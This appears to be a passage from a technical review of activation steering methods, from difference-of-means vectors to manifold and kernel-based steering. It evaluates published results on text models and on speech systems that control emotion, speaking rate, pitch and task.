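| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means detects concepts as well as anything in the table but steers badly, with an average score of 0.239. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so more than three quarters of its answers received at least one zero. When Wu and colleagues prompted the 9B model, the average was 1.07, which means that fewer than half of the answers received a zero.

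These scores are stronger evidence against the difference of means than against linear steering. ReFT-r1 also adds a multiple of one fixed vector, but its vector is trained both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more probable. This training more than doubled the score. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits hidden states with a learned map that is linear apart from an offset. It did better than LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights.

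Prompting still worked better, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the difference-of-means vector scored 0.24 on both. Both models are small by current standards, so the gap could be wider in newer ones. However, the test suits prompting because every concept comes with a description that can go straight into the prompt. A vector might be more useful for a feature that is hard to put into words.

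For every steering method, increasing the vector's size made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, it eventually made the concept less noticeable too.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders. They chose and labelled the autoencoder's features with a supervised procedure, and steering then came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. Poor labels may therefore explain much of the original result. Wu and colleagues had suspected this because their labels came from an automatic procedure that favours individual words over abstract ideas. But the supervised procedure needs labelled examples, and part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they find features without any.

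The linear probe's low score is what the four-point example would lead one to expect, since the best direction for reading a feature need not be the best one to add. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines this with 14 directions running from the probe's direction $w$ to the difference of means $v$. It compares their effects $S$ at an equal level of side effects, using the approximation

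$$\frac{S(w)}{S(v)}\approx\frac{a_w}{a_v}\cos(w,v),$$

where $a_w$ and $a_v$ are the strengths at which the two vectors reach the permitted side effects. The formula assumes that only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means changes the behaviour. Its curve had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured one in all six cases. The probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means and could be 1.3–1.5 times as strong, which gives it roughly 0.3 to 0.7 of the effect.

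### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works a little on every input can have the same average score as one that works well on some inputs and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of questions about a model's opinions, personality and behaviour.

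Each question has two options, labelled A and B, one of which matches the behaviour under study. The method, contrastive activation addition, takes the hidden state at the matching answer minus the hidden state at the other answer, and averages this difference over the training questions. Tan and colleagues added $\lambda$ times the resulting vector at the last token of new questions, for seven values of $\lambda$ from $-1.5$ to 1.5, and recorded

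$$m(\lambda)=\text{logit}(\text{matching answer})-\text{logit}(\text{other answer}).$$

Steerability here is the slope of the straight line that best fits these values. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to promote.

In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The average slope can still be well above zero. For example, if half the slopes were 3 and the other half $-1$, the average would be 1. A random vector would also give negative slopes about half of the time, so slopes scattered around zero may only mean that the vector is unrelated to the behaviour. But some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes, one of them negative, which suggests that the direction of the vector's effect depends on some property of the input.

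Some of the variation between inputs came from the answer format. In many datasets, the vector worked better when the matching answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse, and the same happened with "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, so the vector should not have contained a preference for one of them. The model was easier to push towards one answer than the other, and which answer was easier differed between datasets. This explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

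The vectors carried over fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability with the original prompt and with a changed one was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

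Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, researchers should be able to tell from the training examples whether a vector will work.

### Predicting which vectors will work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for such warning signs in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 of these question sets. It finds that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states point in similar directions, and when the two groups of hidden states are well separated along the line between their means. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

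Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+})+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})},$$

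in which $v$ is the difference of means and each trace is the total variance within one class. In the original four-point example, $v=(2,2)$ and each class has a variance of 1, so the ratio is $8/2=4$.

Across all models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 (58% of the variance). Within models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. When Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, the correlation was still 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. The average cosine between $v$ and the individual differences, which is close to Braun's first measure, predicted steerability nearly as well (0.63–0.82 within models). The number of dimensions the differences occupy predicted it poorly.

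Because a longer $v$ raises both the ratio and the slope that defines steerability, the ratio may have an advantage as a predictor unless all vectors are first scaled to the same length. The average cosine ignores length and predicted steerability almost as well, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A vector can also be right when the ratio is low. In the version of the four-point example where the feature added only $(0.5,0.5)$, steering still worked perfectly, but the ratio would be 0.25 instead of 4. The cosine between $v$ and every paired difference would be 1, so the cosines are a better first check of whether one vector suits all inputs.

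### Other features in the vector

To explain why some datasets give poor vectors, Bhattarai and Alhanai favour the view that the estimated vector contains features besides the intended one. They simulated hidden states as a sum of one target feature and a random selection of others, with slightly overlapping directions. The match between the difference of means and the target's true direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only $-0.33$ with the number of active features and almost none with how much the features' directions overlapped.

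Much of that first correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length $\delta$, and let $T$ be the two classes' variances added together. With $n$ independent examples per class, random variation that fails to average out adds about $T/n$ to the squared length of $v$. The squared cosine between $v$ and the true direction is then roughly

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+T/n}=1-\frac{1}{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

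With 500 examples per class, even a ratio of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.99, so random contamination should have little effect in datasets of this size.

Systematic contamination is more worrying, and the ratio cannot detect it. If the four-point example is reduced to the states $(4,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, neither class has any internal variation, so the ratio is infinite and the cosine is 1, even though the vector $(4,2)$ mixes in a second property. The simulation does not include this kind of contamination, because the other features have the same distribution in both classes. It also assumes that every feature has a direction, so it cannot test whether steering fails because a feature lacks one.

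### Too many concepts for independence

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better data would not remove the problem. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and pushing along one always disturbs others.

One hypothesis describes steering in terms of a cylinder, with an axis and angles around it. For each input, the axis runs from the input's hidden state to a state that expresses the target concept fluently. A steering vector has a part along this axis, a part in a plane perpendicular to it, and a remainder with little effect. The plane contains the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main perpendicular direction of all the other concepts. According to the hypothesis, the angle within this plane determines whether the steering vector helps the target concept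 to appear or favours its competitors.

The axis and the helpful angles both differ between inputs. Gao and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the helpful angles from the axis and the steering vector alone. Three directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ spaced evenly around a plane illustrate why. They add up to zero, so $2a_1+a_2+a_3=a_1$, and strengths of $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,1)$ produce the same vector. Someone who has only the vector can't tell whether one concept changed or all three did.

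They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts from *AxBench* on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. First, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. The concept then needed a higher strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. This counts against the idea that everything off the axis is contamination, because removing contamination should have made the concept appear at a lower strength. However, removing the perpendicular part also shortens the vector. Replacing that part with a random one of equal length would separate the effect of its direction from that of its length.

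The next test compared pairs of inputs. If the axis determined how an input responds, inputs with similar axes should start to show the concept at similar strengths. The correlation was essentially zero ($-0.034$). The hypothesis predicts this, but so does any account in which responses depend on something besides the axis, such as the wording of the instruction.

The proof is also limited to prediction from two vectors, whereas the model's response depends on the whole hidden state, which a researcher can record. A predictor that used the hidden state might still succeed. Overlap between directions is unavoidable, but it can be small. Random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so steering at ten times a feature's normal strength would change the reading of a typical other feature by only about 0.2 of its normal strength. The effect would be larger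 if related concepts share directions, as some do in LLaMA-2, or if many small disturbances add up.

Gao and colleagues cite evidence that separation between classes does not consistently predict steering. This seems to contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai, but both could be right, because a vector's average effect over a dataset could be predictable even if its effect on a single input is not. Bhattarai and Alhanai predict the average, while the cylindrical hypothesis concerns single inputs.

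### The straight path across a circle

The remaining explanation is that the feature is curved. Tan and colleagues point out that a smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, so a small steering step can work whatever the feature's shape. The shape starts to matter when the step is large.

Take the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, give it a radius of 1, and put Monday at an angle of 0°. Thursday is then at about 154°, and the straight line between them comes within

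$$\cos\left(\frac{3\pi}{7}\right)\approx0.22$$

of the centre, where no day lies. The arc from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. Halfway along the arc, the state is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.25 from Monday and Thursday. Halfway along the straight line, these distances are 0.81 and 0.97, so the state is not clearly any day.

Even if the model used only the angle, the middle days, Tuesday and Wednesday, would be the nearest days for only 29% of the straight path, compared with two-thirds of the arc. Between the ends of the straight path, the signal would be weak and would change quickly from one end to the other.

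The straight vector and the arc still end at the same point, so either can be used to replace Monday with Thursday. But the same vector can fail when it is applied to other days. Adding it to Tuesday gives a point 1.76 from the centre at an angle of 136°. The nearest day by angle is Thursday, but the correct answer is Friday, three days after Tuesday.

### Manifold steering

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They collected hidden states at layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, and averaged the states for each correct answer. They then joined the averages in their natural order with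 a spline, a smooth curve through given points.

With $h_0$ and $h_1$ as the averages at the two ends, the paths are

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=s\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big),$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are positions along the spline and $s$ converts a position into a hidden state. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's state with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

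Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single answer. To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average answer probabilities without steering. They then calculated the distance $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$ between the steered probabilities $p$ and the nearest point $q$ on that curve, and averaged it over the path.

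| Task | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve was about 2.8 times better on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for hidden states that would produce the natural sequence of answers. The spline matched the resulting paths better than the straight line did. For days, it explained 77% of the variation in position, against 42% for the line. The search did not require paths to stay near the spline, so this is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's output. But layer 28 is close to the output, and hidden states there could be expected to resemble the answers they are about to produce.

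*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a continuous quantity. Its curve joins hidden states for number distributions with means from 300 to 700. Steering along a straight line took the model's predictions far outside the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

The measure of success in the Llama experiment is somewhat biased towards the curve, because scores are higher when answers resemble unsteered ones all along the path. Both paths have the same ends, so the difference matters only to someone who wants an intermediate value, such as an age between two others.

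The improvement may also not require a non-linear tool. One could move from Monday to Thursday in three straight steps, through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a perfect circle, a straight step between neighbouring days never comes closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius, so this path would avoid nearly all of the problem. Rotating the state within the plane, which is also a linear operation, would avoid it completely. Compared with the ordinary difference of means, the spline mostly adds information about which states lie between the two ends.

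The main drawback of following a curve is that the researchers had to know the order of the values and collect examples of each one. Nobody has a similar ordering for sycophancy or refusal, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. They measured only the next token, so the experiments do not show whether following a curve would keep a long answer coherent.

### Curveball steering

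Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, developed a method that doesn't require knowing the shape beforehand. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which expands each hidden state to include products of its numbers as well as the numbers themselves, then finds the main directions of variation in this larger space. A straight line there is generally a curve in the original space.

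The method first places the training examples in a reduced version of the larger space and finds the direction $\hat z$ from one class mean to the other. For each new token, it places the hidden state $h$ in the same space, moves it along $\hat z$ and maps it back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)+\alpha\hat z\big)+\Big[h-\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ maps a hidden state into the reduced space, and $\phi^{-1}$ approximately reverses that map. The term in square brackets restores whatever the reduced space cannot represent. The same $\alpha$ and $\hat z$ can therefore move two tokens in different directions and by different amounts.

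Raval and colleagues compared this with the difference of means on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, they measured the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For four traits, they had a language model rate open-ended answers out of 100 and measured the increase in the rating.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
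|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball beat the linear vector in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use a model, it won three, lost four and tied one. In Llama, the linear vector raised rudeness by more than three times as much as Curveball did.

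The linear vectors barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised every trait by at least 61 points, so they can steer this model. The strengths tested on the multiple-choice questions may have been too low for Phi. A given $\alpha$ is also not comparable between the two methods, because the linear method takes a step in the space of hidden states and the kernel method takes one in the kernel's space. Comparing the methods at equal side effects would show whether the step's curve or its size made the difference.

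Raval and colleagues also offer direct evidence of curvature. They trained autoencoders on the hidden states and compared the shortest route between two states, measured through the decoder, with the straight-line distance between their codes. The ratio was often well above 1. But a decoder that multiplied every code by three would give a ratio of 3 in a perfectly flat space, so the ratio shows curvature only after a correction for scale. Their finding that different clusters of hidden states need different steering vectors is more persuasive, although a separate straight vector for each cluster might also work.

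Curveball also uses more data and computation than ordinary steering. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept, compared with the 144 examples in *AxBench*. The method has to compare each new hidden state with stored training states and then map the result back from the kernel's space, while ordinary steering only adds a vector to the state.

Both non-linear methods were compared with the difference of means, which is a weak baseline. In *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, and it also works by adding a vector, so a better choice of vector can bring large gains without a non-linear method. Manifold steering's clear improvements came where researchers already knew the order of the values, while Curveball, which had to find the shape itself, had mixed results. A fairer test would compare both methods with ReFT-r1 and prompting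 on the *AxBench* concepts, using the same training examples for each.

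## Whether adding a vector controls a speech model

Steering speech is harder than steering text because the words have to stay the same while the way of speaking them changes. Also, an attribute such as anger or rising pitch develops over many frames, but the usual steering vector is the same in every frame. The phonological vectors that changed voicing or vowel height were applied to single phones, and the edited representations only had to pass through a vocoder. Controlling a whole sentence is harder, and most attempts so far have tried to control emotion.

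### Computed and trained emotion vectors

Many text-to-speech systems have two main parts. A speech language model turns text into a sequence of speech tokens. A flow-matching module then starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a spectrogram. Some systems, such as F5-TTS, have only the flow-matching module. Most text-to-speech systems copy a voice from a short reference recording.

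Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, steered the flow-matching modules of three systems without any training. They synthesised speech from emotional and neutral reference recordings and took the difference between the mean hidden states, which gave one vector for each position in the sequence. They tested each vector by copying it to every position of a new neutral example, synthesising the speech, and recording the probability that emotion2vec, a speech emotion classifier, assigned to the target emotion. They kept the 200 positions with the highest probabilities and combined their vectors into a weighted sum $s$. The weights are a softmax of the probabilities, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another.

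The edit rescales each altered state to its original length:

$$h'=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha s\rVert}\,(h+\alpha s).$$

In F5-TTS, Xie and colleagues added the vector at every fifth layer and at all 32 refinement steps. Their code adds it only at the positions of the reference recording, so in effect it changes the example the system imitates. With $\alpha=2$, the word error rate rose only from 2.14% to 2.79%, and listeners rated how smoothly the emotion grew with the strength at 4.00 out of 5. At $\alpha=3$, the speech could become unintelligible.

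They also removed emotions by subtracting 2.5 times the state's projection onto the vector. Subtracting the projection once would bring the score to zero, so subtracting 2.5 times as much changes the score to −1.5 times its original value (before rescaling). The "erasure" therefore steers in the opposite direction. Listeners still judged that it removed most of the emotion, with an average rating of 4.02 out of 5 for F5-TTS.

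Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, trained the change instead of computing it. They worked on the speech language model of CosyVoice and learned a matrix $W_e$ for each emotion by making the speech tokens of recordings with that emotion more probable:

$$h'=h+\alpha\epsilon\,hW_e,\qquad \epsilon=0.001.$$

Zhou and colleagues call $hW_e$ a steering vector, but it depends on the hidden state. The edit is therefore a linear map, more like the matrices that convert one voice into another than a fixed offset.

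CosyVoice's prompt already named the emotion, and without the trained map, emotion2vec recognised the intended emotion in 69.7% of its output. The map raised this to 74.3%, while fine-tuning the whole model left it at 69.7%. Tripling the map's strength gave 75.9% but raised the word error rate from 7.9% to 11.6%. Zhou and colleagues also picked that strength on the test set. Ten listeners rated the emotional expression at 3.96 out of 5 with the map at its normal strength and 3.67 without it. The map was not compared with a trained fixed vector, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a matrix.

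### When the same classifier selects and grades

*EmoSteer-TTS* used the emotion2vec classifier to filter the recordings used to build the vectors, choose the positions and evaluate the output. If emotion2vec wrongly classified high-pitched speech as angry, the vector for anger could encode high pitch instead and still score well.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, measured the effect of a similar circularity in a text model. Their art installation generates a story about a storm, and a probe picks whichever steered passage best matches the intensity wanted at that point. According to the same probe, the passages followed the target almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. When the artist rated a sample without the surrounding story, the correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for prompting. The probe was thus somewhat flattering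 but right about which method worked better. (The artist's earlier ratings had trained the probe, so the check is not fully independent.)

Xie and colleagues also checked the result with a second network, SenseVoice. For F5-TTS, similarity to real emotional speech rose from 0.07 to 0.29 when measured with emotion2vec and from 0.04 to 0.26 with SenseVoice. Both gains are 0.22, so the choice of positions probably did not exploit quirks of emotion2vec. Choosing among a few hundred positions is also a much weaker search than following a classifier's gradient. But two classifiers can make the same mistakes, and the listeners rated naturalness, smoothness and removal without having to identify the emotion.

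In *EmoShift*, the classifier had no part in training, and listeners compared versions of the same sentence at neighbouring strengths. They found the stronger version more intense in 68% of pairs for surprise and 64% for anger, but only 49% for happiness. The classifier results for happiness were consistent with this, as accuracy at triple strength was no better than without the map. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) makes accents neutral without an external classifier, which avoids the problem at the building stage.

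### Mixing emotions by adding vectors

If each emotion has its own direction, a mixture should be a weighted sum,

$$v_{\text{mix}}=\sum_e p_e v_e,$$

where $p_e$ is the share of emotion $e$. Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, tested this in both parts of CosyVoice2. They took the target shares from recordings on which human annotators had disagreed about the emotion.

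The first experiment compared the geometry of the speech language model and the flow-matching module. At the best layer of the speech language model, a linear probe recognised emotions with an accuracy of 0.80 for familiar speakers and 0.71 for new ones. In the flow-matching module, accuracy fell from 0.89 for familiar speakers to 0.62 for new ones, which suggests that the way emotion is represented there depends on the speaker's voice.

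They also estimated the local dimension of the hidden states from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane. If emotions vary along different directions, pooling them should raise the dimension. The estimate rose by 0.84 on average in the speech language model but fell by 1.48 in the flow-matching module. Pooling equal amounts of several kinds of data can't lower the actual dimension, so the estimate must also reflect something else, such as how densely the samples lie. The probe results are better evidence of the difference between the two parts.

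The table gives steering results at the higher of the two strengths tested in each setting. The rank correlation compares the increases in each emotion's probability with the target ranking. The last two columns are for CREMA-D, a collection that also supplied some of the vectors.

| Part steered | Rank correlation, CREMA-D | Rank correlation, IEMOCAP | Probability of target emotions | Speaker similarity |
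|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.065 | 0.871 |
| Speech language model | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.870 |
| Flow matching | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.807 |
| Both | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.808 |

Steering the speech language model kept the voice intact and ranked the emotions best, but the correlation was low, at about 0.2. The weighted sum made the target emotions more probable, but their proportions followed the weights only loosely. The comparison between the parts is also slightly uneven, because Wang and colleagues used a classifier to choose frames for the flow-matching vectors, as in *EmoSteer-TTS*, but not for the other vectors.

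The paper's conclusion that steering the speech language model and flow matching together causes interference rests on weak evidence. Joint steering was tested at strengths of 1 and 2, and at 1 it ranked the emotions slightly better than steering flow matching alone on both datasets. Steering the speech language model alone worked best at a strength of 5. If the joint strength applied to both parts, the speech language model may have been steered too weakly to contribute much.

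### Emotion in a model that listens while it speaks

Moshi is a full-duplex speech model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It produces 12.5 frames of audio a second, along with text of what it is about to say. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) tested whether adding difference-of-means vectors could make Moshi sound angry, happy, sad or surprised.

To build the vectors, Kuli replaced Moshi's audio output with real recordings of ten speakers, so that the model processed each recording as its own speech. The mean hidden state near the end of the emotional recordings, minus the same mean for neutral ones, gave a vector $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Kuli scaled each to length one, $\hat v_\ell$, and added

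$$0.30\left(1-\frac{\ell}{31}\right)r_\ell\,\hat v_\ell$$

at layers 0, 8 and 24 in every frame, where $r_\ell$ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. The push was thus 30% of that length at layer 0 but only about 7% at layer 24.

In one test, Moshi had to speak 720 emotionally neutral sentences, so only the delivery could change. The table shows the average probability that emotion2vec assigned to the requested emotion, alongside its average for real speech, which Kuli calls the ceiling.

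| Requested emotion | Real speech | Steered speech | Share of ceiling | Strongest other emotion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.717 | 0.177 | 25% | Happiness, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.633 | 0.481 | 76% | Surprise, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.448 | 0.650 | 145% | Happiness, 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.458 | 0.136 | 30% | Happiness, 0.463 | 71.5% |

Without steering, the word error rate was already high at 24.3%, perhaps partly because Kuli used a compressed version of the model. When the speech was steered towards anger or surprise, the classifier detected happiness more than any other emotion. The same happened when Moshi replied freely to emotional speech. In those replies, anger reached 26% of the ceiling and surprise 31%, while happiness fell to 52% and sadness to 70%.

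The 145% figure for sadness is misleading because Kuli filtered the steered clips but did not filter the real speech the same way. The filter removed clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voiced sound, since emotion2vec classifies silence as sad. A filtered set of real sad recordings scored 0.720, which would put steered sadness at about 90%. On the same basis, anger and surprise would be at 22–23%, so their failure does not depend on the filter.

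Four random vectors of the same length hardly changed the emotion scores. The probability of happiness was between 0.16 and 0.24, compared with 0.18 without steering, and the word error rate stayed below 29%. The emotion vectors therefore do more than disturb the model. However, random directions are a weak control, as in the LEACE experiments. A vector for another difference between recordings, such as loudness, would be a stricter control.

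### Why anger came out as happiness

A linear probe on Moshi's hidden states at layer 24 distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with an accuracy of 0.68 for speakers not in its training data, where guessing would give 0.33. So the hidden states contained information about these emotions, but the steering vectors contained little of it.

Kuli built each vector twice, from separate halves of the ten speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The two happiness vectors had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had 0.59. For anger and happiness, then, changing the speakers altered the vector about as much as changing the emotion to surprise. The cosine between the two sadness vectors, however, was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the emotion closest to it.

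The difference of means between angry and neutral recordings captures everything that sets the two groups apart, not just anger. Angry, happy and surprised speech all differ from neutral speech largely by being livelier. At layer 24, the vectors for these three emotions had cosines of 0.89–0.94 with their main shared direction, so this direction accounts for roughly 80–90% of their squared length.

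Kuli tested on 240 sentences whether removing the shared part of the anger vector would leave a purer anger. The probability of anger fell from 0.184 to 0.016. The remainder may well separate anger from happiness, but without the shared part nothing moves neutral speech away from neutral. Removing only half of the shared part worked much better. The probability of anger rose from 0.184 to 0.288, the score for happiness dropped from 0.334 to 0.162, and the word error rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. This is plausible because halving the shared part can make it about as large as the specific part. For a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to the shared direction, the shared part becomes 0.45 and the rest is 0.44. But the same treatment lowered surprise from 0.139 to 0.044.

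Moshi's limits explain some of the remaining shortfall. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through Moshi's output codes without steering, their anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. Measured against this reduced maximum, steered speech reached 56% for anger and 85% for happiness, but only 30% for surprise. All the scores come from the emotion2vec classifier rather than human listeners, so the classifier could be causing some of the drift towards happiness.

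### Speaking rate and pitch

Speaking rate is much easier to isolate than emotion, because software can speed up or slow down a recording without changing the words, voice or pitch. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) sped up and slowed down 500 utterances, then subtracted the mean state for slow speech from the mean state for fast speech to get the vector. When they used naturally fast and slow recordings instead, the gap between the means was one-sixth as large, and they had to add the vector at three to six times the strength.

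They compared two ways of using the direction. With $\hat v$ as its unit vector, $c$ as the mean state for normal speech and $t$ as the desired score, these are

$$h'=h+t\,\hat v\quad\text{(adding)},\qquad h'=h+\big(t-\hat v\cdot(h-c)\big)\hat v\quad\text{(clamping)}.$$

Clamping sets the score to $t$, whatever it was before. This stops shifts from accumulating as a speech language model builds each frame on the ones before it. If each frame kept 80% of the previous frame's shift, adding 1 at every frame would make the total shift approach 5, while clamping would hold it at 1. These are the results for a strong slow-down in three systems.

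| System | Words per second: unsteered, added, clamped | Word error rate: unsteered, added, clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54, 0.56, 2.14 | 6.6%, 86.1%, 8.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 3.48, 0.67, 2.05 | 13.5%, 40.6%, 9.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.44, 2.13, 2.46 | 7.3%, 55.3%, 16.2% |

When the vector was added, 92% of Qwen3-TTS's attempts never finished. For moderate changes, which rule worked better depended on the system. A probe could predict the rate from almost every layer, but steering worked only around the middle of the network.

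Pitch is a harder case because a tune changes over time. In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) generated 90 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they ended with a full stop or a question mark. In the system CSM, a backbone transformer produces one hidden state per frame, and a smaller network uses that state to generate most of the audio. Pitch rose on the final word in 17% of the statements and 93% of the questions. Swapping the backbone's states for the final word between the two versions almost exactly reversed these rates, to 90% of the statements and 17% of the questions.

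Adding one fixed vector, the difference of means, had much less effect than the swap. It raised the share of statements with rising pitch to 39% and lowered the share of questions with rising pitch to 38%. Adding the direction of a probe changed almost nothing. Vectors from recordings of people imitating particular tunes, added during generation, moved 56–72% of recordings in CSM and a second system to the other pattern. These vectors could make the pitch broadly rise or fall but could not select a precise tune. The swap may work so much better because it supplies a different state for each frame, while the fixed vector changes every frame in the same way. A vector that changed over the course of the word would test this.

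### Steering speech-language models towards a task

Some speech-language models take a recording and an instruction and answer in text. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the instruction with a vector. They paired the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, such as translating. The vector was the difference between the two sets' mean hidden states at the last prompt token. They added it at one layer, at every position, including the audio. Adding it only at the text positions raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 8.35% to 14.90%.

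They did the same for emotion recognition and for describing sounds. This table gives word error rates on clean read speech and accuracy at recognising four emotions, this time measured against human labels.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio, word errors | Qwen2-Audio, emotion | Phi-4, word errors | Phi-4, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.94% | 70.0% | 2.26% | 44.0% |
| Vector | 6.03% | 63.2% | 2.11% | 41.2% |
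| Prompt and vector | 2.52% | 74.2% | 1.78% | 45.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, no prompt | 8.14% | 75.3% | 4.28% | 43.9% |

Without a prompt, adding the transcription vector cut Qwen2-Audio's average word error rate on four sets of read speech from 240% to 8.35%, while a random vector only cut it to 197%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of wrong words. A vector built from one collection of recordings worked almost equally well on another. Combining the transcription vector with a prompt also more than halved the variation between three wordings of the prompt.

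The baselines are a little weak. Baroudi and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for the vector but did not tune the prompts, and the fine-tuning used only 50–300 recordings and overfitted. The vector alone also did not specify when to stop or which script to use, and the models often continued after the end of the recording or wrote Russian and Arabic in Latin letters. A second vector for the script cut Phi-4's character error rate for Russian from 91.4% to 62.2%, but did not help with Arabic.

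### Curvature, entanglement or poor estimates

Adding a fixed vector works best for controlling things that stay the same throughout a recording and that researchers can isolate, such as the task or the speaking rate. It also works for sadness and for raising or lowering the overall pitch. It works poorly for separating anger, surprise and happiness, setting the proportions of a mixture, or producing a particular tune.

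Adding a vector sometimes works poorly partly because the vector was poorly estimated. In two cases, a better vector improved the results without a nonlinear method. The direction for speaking rate had a much stronger effect when the slow and fast recordings used to estimate it matched in everything else. Halving one component of the anger vector made the speech both angrier and more intelligible.

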